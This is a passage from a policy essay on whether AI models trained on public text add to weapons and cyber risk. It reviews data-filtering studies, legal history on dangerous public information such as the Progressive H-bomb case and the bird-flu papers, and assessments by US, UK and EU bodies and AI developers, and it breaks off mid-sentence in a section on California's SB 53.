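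The researchers did not count the cost of finding the excluded data, because most of it is public. For text, O'Brien and colleagues expected that cost to matter, and thought that assembling good material on hazardous subjects might take tens of thousands of dollars and much expert time. A filter is therefore easiest to undo when the missing material is easy to find, which is also when premise 3 is most plausible and a model adds least. When the material is scattered and hard to recognise, the filter is harder to undo, but the claim that attackers can "already read" the material is weaker.

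### Larger models

Maiwald and colleagues found that filters have more effect as models grow, as did Rathi and Radford. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a similar trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights. This counts against the idea that a bigger model easily infers whatever is missing, at least at these sizes. But in each case the researchers measured the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, which can widen while both models improve, as the table shows for viral proteins. An attacker using the filtered model benefits from whatever it can do, even if an unfiltered model would have been much better.

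A commercial example from October 2026 fits this pattern. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

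The filtered version failed 19.0% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the unfiltered version, but it could still do most of the test tasks. It also outperformed Moonshot's previous model. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and the company had a reason to present its precautions as effective. If the figures are right, removing the text slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability without reversing it. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which probably include much of what a hacker needs.

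### Whether the knowledge comes back

One reading of these results is that the training text matters, because removing data reliably lowered the target ability and usually left other abilities intact. Another is that it matters less as models improve, because they will recover the missing knowledge by reasoning or by looking it up.

The claim that a model could reason its way to hazardous knowledge removed from its training text is still mostly a forecast. A commenter on *Deep Ignorance* argued that a model which has never read about bombs might work out how to build one from general physics and chemistry, if someone asked for a device with the right properties. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for other uses. The argument is sound in principle, since people once worked these things out themselves.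 But in experiments where models had to infer facts from multiple documents, they recovered even simple ones unreliably. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

Retrieval is already a problem, since even the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use text that the researchers gave them. O'Brien and colleagues, who were trying to make models safer, played this down in a 2025 footnote. Like premise 3, their argument was that if a model has to search for hazardous information, a person could run the same search, so the model adds little.

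Kyle O'Brien, who co-led that work, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that he relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He knows how to code, yet he now gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model can carry out work based on a document as well as find it, so it can still help someone who could have found the document alone. O'Brien worries that his paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. His example of uplift comes from software, where agents can do the work without anyone in a laboratory.

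The first reading is therefore right about what a model knows without help, and the second becomes more important as models gain tools. A filter's protection depends on who controls those tools. A company that hosts a closed model can decide what the model may search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database open only to trusted users, which would turn the model's ability to use supplied text into an advantage. The developer of an open-weight model controls neither the search tools nor any later training. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that developer can build into the weights, but O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient on its own.

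## How earlier law treated dangerous knowledge drawn from public sources

Long before language models existed, officials had to decide how to treat dangerous knowledge that people could assemble from public sources. Publishers told them that restricting public information protects nobody, the same argument now made about public training text. Officials often replied that public facts can reveal more together than separately, as Swanson later found in medical journals. How well either argument worked depended on whom the government wanted to restrain and what that person meant to do.

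### Weapon designs from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two young physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources. Four countries had tested atomic bombs by then, and American analysts worried about the next country to do so, which they called the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, has collected the surviving records of the Nth Country Experiment.

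David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reactions could reveal that they were on the right track. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

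This is good evidence that secrecy could not stop a capable team from designing a bomb, but weaker evidence about anyone else. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A country would also have needed plutonium, from a plant that might cost $60 million to build and employ several hundred people. The laboratory measured only what researchers who study uplift now call a baseline.

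The government still treated bomb designs as dangerous to publish. Under the Atomic Energy Act, design information is secret from the moment somebody creates it, whatever its sources, so the physicists needed security clearances to handle their own work. Frank could say publicly only that they had used unclassified sources and had succeeded. When the Department of Energy released the reports decades later, it removed even the list of public works that the physicists had consulted. That list would have shown readers which works to look for.

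In 1979 the US government sued The Progressive over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine had sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, but refused when the department asked for changes to the technical parts. According to Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the defendants said the material was "readily available to any diligent seeker" and that other countries had it or could get it. The government replied that the article contained central ideas nobody had published. It also claimed the power to censor information from public sources if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

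Warren accepted the claim about unpublished ideas. After reading the experts' statements, he found that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used. He was also sympathetic to the claim about collected facts. A writer needs expertise to recognise relevant information and ask the right questions, so a finished article can give readers more than its sources would. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, which few of the magazine's readers could have done.

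The judge feared that a medium-sized country would save time by avoiding mistakes. He was not worried about individuals, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." As an example of such a mistake, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their reasoning about chain reactions. No other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. The magazine called the information easy to obtain, yet only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first one was exploded.

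On 26 March 1979, Judge Warren barred The Progressive from publishing the technical parts of its article. As far as he knew, it was the first order of its kind in American history. He relied on a "disparity of risk": wrongly barring publication would damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. This reasoning favours the government whenever it can describe a large enough catastrophe, so the outcome depends heavily on how carefully the court examines the likelihood of that catastrophe.

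Because the judge found that some of the ideas were not public, he did not have to decide whether the government may suppress an article assembled entirely from public facts. No higher court decided that question either. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine, which the order had kept from publishing Morland's article for about six months, published it soon afterwards.

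### Secrets made of unclassified facts

American classification rules apply the same reasoning to the government's own files. Section 1.7(e) of Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". The relationship must itself qualify for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. An earlier order had the same wording, and while it was in force the Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

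Security specialists have long disagreed about whether to classify compilations of unclassified information. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which appeared in an earlier form in 1992, presents the case against doing so: a rival who can obtain every piece can assemble them himself, so classifying the compilation only adds cost and makes the classification system look foolish. The Atomic Energy Commission took this view in 1958, ruling that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified. A year later it considered shipping records. Each might show only a trivial quantity of material, but enough of them together would show how much the programme was handling. The Commission responded by classifying enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

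The chapter also points out how hard it is to decide when a list of unclassified facts becomes secret. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, officials have to decide whether a list of 23 is secret, and whether a list of 499 is.

The chapter also argues, less convincingly, that if no single unclassified item would cause damage, no collection of them would either. This assumes that damage comes only from individual items, but combining items can reveal something that none of them contains, as with Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis. The chapter partly allows for this by letting officials classify what an expert adds to a compilation, such as a selection of the reliable data or comments on their accuracy. Deciding which measurements belong in a handbook takes a chemist's expertise, unlike copying land records onto a map, which a clerk could do.

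Courts have often deferred to the government on whether a collection of unclassified facts can be kept secret. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. An Army regulation said that a single unit's rating was unclassified, and a trial court noted that different people could ask for the ratings one at a time. An appeals court let the Army withhold the set, mainly because generals swore that the Army had always treated such ratings as secret.

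Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no authority over a private citizen who compiles facts from newspapers. The Atomic Energy Act has no such explicit limit, and the government used it against The Progressive.

### Public records and published technology

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a compilation of public facts on privacy grounds. A journalist and a press group had asked for the FBI's criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Such a record lists arrests, charges and convictions, many of which anyone can find in local police and court files. A lower court thought that little privacy remained in facts already on public record. The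 Supreme Court disagreed because finding the scattered files takes a long search, which a single summary makes unnecessary. It referred to the "practical obscurity" of the information.

The justices therefore rejected the idea that a fact must be either public or private. But they were deciding what the government must release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter could still visit every courthouse and publish what he found.

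Export controls take the opposite approach. A company often needs a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, but the Commerce Department's rules generally exclude published technology, meaning technology made available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. The State Department's rules on military technology have a similar exclusion. These exclusions apply no matter how much work it took to gather the material. The reason is practical, since a licence requirement cannot stop foreigners from reading what is already public.

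In 2020, the Commerce Department made an exception to this approach for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Those files remain controlled even after someone posts them online. The exception suggests that officials distinguished information people can read from information a machine can use directly.

In January 2025 the department applied the publication rule to AI. It decided to require licences for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the controls. Alaga and Chen's warning about post-AI baselines applies to controls designed this way. In May 2025, just before companies had to begin complying, the department announced that it would rescind the controls.

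### The bird-flu papers

In a brief to Warren in 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. One arose in 2011 over bird-flu research. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Both teams had submitted papers to scientific journals.

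The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in December 2011 advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this advice. Redaction also required a way to get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and none existed. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers and favoured publishing them in full after a delay.

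In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

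The board had new text and new information when it reversed its advice, so the reversal does not prove that the first advice was wrong. The case also differs from most disputes about public text because the details were not yet public, so officials still had a choice about publication, which would be irreversible.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal Science. It granted the licence, but his institution challenged the requirement because European rules exempt basic research and information in the public domain. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that neither exemption applied. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exemptions applied.

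### Bomb-making instructions and free speech

Bomb-making instructions are a cleaner test of the argument because the US government agreed that they were already public. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein then proposed making it a crime to teach bomb-making to people who would use it for crime. During the U.S. Senate's debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she recalled that the Senate had passed her amendment twice by unanimous consent, but negotiators with the House had removed it. Congress had ordered a study instead.

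In the resulting report, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone could easily obtain detailed instructions for making bombs. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely about explosives and similar weapons, and one website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the books were ordinary manuals for road builders and farmers. Investigators had often found bombers with such manuals, but the department acknowledged that it sometimes had no hard evidence that the bombers had used them, and it could not say how many would have failed without them.

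The department recommended a new law because it distinguished the information from what a person does with it, even though the argument about public text implies that such a law would have been pointless. For example, an architecture professor may show his students a bank's blueprint. But if he gives it to robbers to help them rob the bank, and they do, he is an accomplice, even if he found the blueprint in a newspaper.

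Public availability matters much more when the government wants to stop someone from publishing to everybody. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. It held that the government may punish someone for publishing true, lawfully obtained information only if the punishment is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. The Department of Justice accepted that keeping bomb recipes from violent people is such an interest, but it doubted that a ban on some manuals could be narrowly tailored while encyclopedias and government handbooks contained the same information. The table summarises the Department's conclusions.

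| What a person does with public bomb-making instructions | Could Congress punish it? |
|---|---|
| Publishes them, foreseeing that some reader may misuse them | Almost certainly not |
| Publishes them with a general call to violence | Not for the call, unless it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking |
| Publishes them in order to help unknown criminals | Probably, though the purpose may be hard to prove |
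| Gives them to someone, knowing that he plans a crime | Probably, if Congress drafts the law narrowly |
| Gives them to someone in order to help him commit a crime | Yes |

The imminence test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects people who advocate lawbreaking in general terms. The department argued that the test does not fit instructions, because teaching someone how to commit a crime next spring can help him as much as urging him to commit it today.

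A lawsuit tested whether the First Amendment protects a publisher that intends to help criminals it doesn't know. Paladin Enterprises had sold a manual for contract killers, and a buyer followed parts of it when he murdered three people. Paladin conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it had intended criminals to use the book. A trial court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protected Paladin anyway, which the Justice Department considered a mistake. An appeals court agreed with the department in 1997. Few publishers are likely to concede such intent again, so the decision may not apply to many others.

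Congress passed a version of Feinstein's proposal in 1999. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code creates two offences. The first is teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving such information to a particular person, knowing that the person intends to use it that way. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The law's definition of weapons of mass destruction includes biological weapons.

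Neither offence requires the information to be secret or hard to find. A defendant cannot escape conviction by showing that his pupil could have read the same thing in a library, so Congress was willing to regulate conduct that added nothing to what was already public. But the statute limits only what people may do with public knowledge and does not try to stop it from circulating, so it does not cover a publisher who merely expects that some unknown reader will do harm.

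A law that depends on intent or knowledge is hard to apply to AI. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in 2024 that AI programs lack intentions, so the law should hold the people who build and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib of the University of Houston argued the opposite in 2024, because a model's output does not express anyone's message. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech. If courts agree with Salib, the limits that the Justice Department described in 1997 will restrict rules about models much less than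 rules about books.

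## How official reviews have judged the argument

Governments began to assess the risk from language models before anyone had run a large trial, so their early conclusions rest on expert opinion and a few small studies. Governments also compared the models with different baselines, and the choice of baseline sometimes largely determined the conclusion.

### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing federal agencies to prepare for "dual-use foundation models", which he defined as large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. His first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

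Under this definition, a model would qualify if it made published biology easy enough for an amateur to use, even if it revealed nothing secret and its developer had trained it to refuse requests for such help. Biden's officials had therefore avoided premises 1 and 2. But they did not specify the baseline, so agencies still had to decide whether to compare a model with a library, a search engine or the previous year's models.

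The definition also covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights. That threshold looked arbitrary within six months, when Meta released a model with 8 billion weights that beat its older 70-billion-weight model on several benchmarks.

### NTIA's finding of July 2024

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, invited comments in February 2024 and received 332. It published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that July, drawing heavily on the comments.

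The most important finding for the argument about public text is in NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter. NTIA wrote that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks relative to open source information resources on the Internet". The tasks concern CBRN weapons, and "open source" here means publicly available. This finding is premise 4, limited to the models of mid-2024. NTIA also came close to premise 2 when it contrasted biological design tools, which might create new information, with LLMs, which spread information that is already widely available.

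The evidence for that sentence was thin. Its footnote cites no trial and only mentions AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, as a counterpoint. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA relied repeatedly on RAND's January 2024 trial, which found no statistically significant gain from using a model but did not show that there was no gain.

A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had cited the same RAND trial and written that it "remains unclear" how the CBRN information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. If the comparison with search engines was unclear, NTIA could not also know that no model offered uplift. The claim of no uplift is more useful to opponents of regulation, but the earlier statement fits the evidence better.

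NTIA also warned that future models might be different, especially if developers trained them on confidential, proprietary or "heavily curated" datasets relevant to CBRN, or greatly improved the models' multi-step reasoning. Training on confidential data would make premise 1 false. Curated data could be entirely public, but experts would already have made the selection that beginners find hard. Better reasoning would help a model combine facts from separate sources. Six weeks after NTIA published its report, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

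The agency's second reason for calm was another application of the Blocker Principle, that someone who can design a weapon still has to make it.

NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks from open models uncertain. Attackers had been getting better tools for years, many of them free, so the models might only continue that trend. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of tricking people, and thought hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around models. The operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 make that last point look doubtful, although those attackers used Claude, a closed model.

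### What NTIA counted as added risk

In NTIA's *Background* chapter, the agency set three conditions for calling a risk "marginal":

- Open-weight models must pose more of it than closed models do.
- Large general-purpose models must pose more of it than smaller models and other technology, such as search engines.
- It must come from future open releases, over and above the models already released.

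These conditions suited NTIA's question of whether to restrict open weights, but not the broader question of whether models in general add risk. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 4% chance with either an open or a closed model. Models then add three percentage points, but NTIA would record no marginal risk, because open and closed models add the same amount. The agency's overall conclusion about marginal risk therefore cannot support premise 4, and anyone who cites NTIA for that premise can rely only on its one sentence about the internet.

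The third condition also creates the problem that Alaga and Chen later described, because each open release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more.

Commenters with very different views, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil-society groups, had asked for this kind of analysis. GitHub, which hosts software, wanted officials to consider dangerous information in books and internet searches, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions. Companies that release or host open models had an interest in a test that would make new rules hard to justify. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the same test and found much more reason to worry.

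### The Johns Hopkins objection

In its March 2024 *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed with sceptics that the published studies had found no statistically significant help from models in planning an attack, and that a competent plan is far from a weapon. But it called these points "cold comfort" because current models were a "poor proxy" for future ones.

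One of its reasons was a pattern in OpenAI's trial. Experts who had GPT-4 scored higher than experts without it on all five measures of accuracy, though no difference was statistically significant. If each measure had been an independent coin toss, the chance of all five favouring GPT-4 would have been 1 in 32. But the same people produced all five scores, so the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. It was still a reason to run a larger trial before concluding that there was no effect.

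The center also pointed out that no study had measured how much a model trained specifically on virology literature would help, or what an LLM could do together with a biological design tool. It doubted that the effects of filtering would last in an open-weight model. Less than a month after the release of Evo, the genome model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. NTIA quoted this example in its own report.

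Finally, the center argued that the physical obstacles were shrinking. Machines were doing more laboratory work, researchers could rent some of them remotely, and LLMs had shown that they could direct them. This responds to the Blocker Principle, because a person's lack of manual skill matters less if a machine does the pipetting. How much that helps an attacker depends on whether the laboratory's owner checks who its customers are and what they are making, and *AI Biorisk* proposed putting the controls at that point.

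The center wanted the government to plan for "a reasonable probability" that open models would give meaningful help with biological weapons, and to consider narrow export controls on the most worrying ones. It acknowledged the benefits of open models and did not ask for a general ban.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter compares three options. Restricting open weights might keep dangerous models from some attackers and rival states, but it would also slow safety research, send talent abroad and achieve little if other countries kept releasing models. Some commenters also thought it would violate the First Amendment. Promoting openness would burden developers least but leave the government poorly placed to spot problems early. NTIA chose the third option, which is to monitor the models and keep the power to act.

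The NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that even with a perfect forecast of what models will do, measuring their marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult".

Under NTIA's monitoring proposal, officials would choose indicators for each risk, set thresholds in advance and consider intervening when a model crossed one. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restricting weights works only within that time. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

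An appendix shows how officials might decide how to respond to weapons risks. They would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. They would then choose whether to restrict certain models, restrict materials, or put security controls on the further training that customers can give closed models.

| Where the materials come from | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
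|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or training controls |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

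NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as policy. The grid does not consider whether the model's information is public. Under it, officials could restrict a chatbot that could walk an average adult through making a weapon from things in a local shop, even if every step came from a library book. The grid is less useful for the cases Anthropic reported in 2026, because it mostly recommends doing little about people with doctorates. It would call for little response to a model that saves trained scientists six months of work.

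Opponents of regulation welcomed the report. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be* called it "a taste of sanity" and praised NTIA for understanding that building a weapon is often harder than knowing how to build it. The newsletter's writer also liked the grid, but asked whether restricting information was better than changing the supply chain where regulation is light. A reader replied that the agency had kept the option of restricting future weights, and that the priority was to make sure it could actually use that option.

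That reply is a fair reading of the report. NTIA also recommended that the government encourage audits of some closed models and require them where it has the authority. It wanted "significant evidence of risk" before access to a model was restricted, but did not require such evidence before a model was tested.

### NIST's draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued draft guidance for developers in July 2024 and a revised version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. The guidance was voluntary, which may explain its friendly reception. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) commended the first draft and asked for additions, including a way to report misuse after release. The center belongs to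 ITIF, which five months earlier had told policymakers that LLMs added little to biological threats. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, reports that NIST adopted many of its suggestions in the second draft.

NIST limited the guidance to marginal risk, measured against the tools an attacker already has, "such as existing models or other digital tools". Earlier models are therefore part of the baseline. NIST was more careful than NTIA about the rest of the calculation. It said developers should ask whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success and also whether it increases the number of people able to attack, the damage they could do or how often they could try. It noted that help from a model could make a complex project look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Either effect could bring in new attackers, who are not counted in uplift trials.

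The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recognised that the added risk depends on the attacker. A professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot, while a graduate with no mentor may gain more. It therefore advised developers to assess each kind of attacker separately.

For developers who cannot afford laboratory trials, the guidance suggests comparing their model with one that has already been tested. If a laboratory trial found that model A gives real help, and model B scores much lower than A on written troubleshooting questions, B's developer may conclude that B is a manageable risk. This reasoning requires the new model to be less able than the tested one. The best laboratory trial so far tested the models of mid-2025 and got an inconclusive result, so developers cannot use it to conclude that a stronger 2026 model is a manageable risk.

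NIST listed filtering hazardous data among possible safeguards and acknowledged that a developer might have to delay a model if no available safeguard was enough. It also advised leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer measures and the risk it accepts, because real attackers may have more time and resources than testers.

NIST (2025) released this draft on 15 January and invited comments until 15 March. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. A later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidance as still an active project in August 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and according to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. NTIA's recommendations had included testing open models as they appear.

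### European, British and international assessments

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code must always assess the risk that a model helps someone carry out a CBRN attack, including by lowering the barriers for malicious people. As in Biden's order, the assessment concerns what people become able to do, regardless of where the information came from.

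Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. The Code allows some comparison between models. For example, a company can do without outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. This is narrower than Meta's or Microsoft's use of competitors' models, because it requires someone to have examined the reference model and found its risks acceptable.

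Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so its findings rest on more direct evidence than NTIA's did. In May 2024, two months before NTIA's report, it announced that several models answered more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The test showed that models had knowledge most non-experts lack, but it could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group using only the internet. In December 2025 the institute reported a result that included this comparison. Non-experts who had a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. This contradicts NTIA's sentence for newer models, but only on written plans, since it did not test the laboratory work.

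The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research and adds no new trials. It found that general-purpose models could give expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remained uncertain how much this raised the real risk, given the practical difficulty of making a weapon. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which officials may adopt ineffective rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for firm proof. NTIA had raised the same problem when it warned that evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after the model's release.

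### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous help with CBRN weapons, partly because novices in its planning trial did better with Claude. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

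In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps people with some basic relevant training create *known* biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which avoids the problem of a rising baseline in NTIA's and NIST's methods.

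Under Anthropic's newer thresholds, CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic puts its first threshold, CB-1, where a model makes existing knowledge usable, even though people have made the known weapons before and much of the relevant science is in print. If premises 2 and 3 of the argument about public text were enough to show that a model adds no risk, nothing would fall under CB-1, and a company would need to worry only about CB-2.

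The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. A company that warns that its model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and strict standards can burden smaller rivals. But safeguards cost money and annoy scientists who pay to use the models, and a company that admits its product could help a poisoner invites lawsuits. The larger weakness is that no laboratory trial has tested novices using 2026 models, so the finding about Opus 5.5 depends on other tests and on Anthropic's judgement of them.

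### Whether the 2024 finding still holds

NTIA wrote about "current models", so later releases can't make its statement false about the models of mid-2024. But the statement was probably overstated even then, because a small null result and an acknowledged uncertainty could support the claim that nobody had shown uplift, but not the claim that no model offered it.

The sentence is no longer true of today's models for written work. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with mid-2025 models answered far more accurately than novices with web search, and the British result is consistent with this. The trials available to NTIA had found nothing significant on these sorts of tasks. Models have also improved most in multi-step reasoning, one of the areas NTIA told officials to watch.

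It is still unknown whether AI models help people finish more laboratory work, because Hong and colleagues' trial was inconclusive and companies have since replaced the models it tested. A sceptic can fairly say that no one has shown a significant increase, but NTIA has not shown that there is none.

The policy advice has held up better than the finding. NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence was insufficient in both directions, so its advice did not depend on uplift being zero. But it also advised repeating the assessment as models changed, and anyone who quotes the 2024 conclusion against regulating a 2026 model is ignoring that advice.

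### Who should have to prove what

*Propaganda or Science?* puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ban open models, and NTIA largely agreed about restrictions on access. The European rules instead put the burden on developers, who must show that a model's risks are acceptable. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily went further, adding safeguards because they could not rule out a danger.

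Each approach has a serious flaw. If regulators must prove harm first, a developer that runs no trials benefits from the resulting lack of evidence. The proof will also usually concern models that people have stopped using. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial's last session, and by then companies had released newer models. If developers must prove safety, they may face an impossible task, because no trial can show that a model will never help anybody. That approach also lets a large enough imagined catastrophe justify any restriction, as Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" did in the hydrogen-bomb case.

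It helps to require more evidence for measures that cost more. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and a testing rule costs the industry $50 million a year. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points. A ban on open weights that costs $20 billion a year in lost research and competition would have to lower that chance by 20 percentage points. These figures are invented, and real estimates of costs and benefits would be rough, but the gap is so wide that evidence far too weak to justify the ban could be more than enough to justify the testing rule.

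Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and different parties can bear them. Developers have the unreleased models, the usage records and the money for trials, so it seems reasonable to make them produce the evidence. Governments could still have to persuade a court or legislature before stopping a release. That division is close to what NTIA proposed when it supported compulsory audits in some cases and demanded significant evidence for restrictions. It works less well for open weights, because a government that is persuaded a month after the release can no longer stop it.

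## How laws and bills exclude information that is already public

California's SB 53, which sets rules for frontier models, does not count a danger as a "catastrophic risk" if it comes from information that people can already get elsewhere. A bill in Congress has nearly the same clause. Both still apply to developers whose models learned entirely from public text. Their sponsors accepted that some answers add no danger, but still saw a need for rules on the models.

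### What SB 53 leaves out

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

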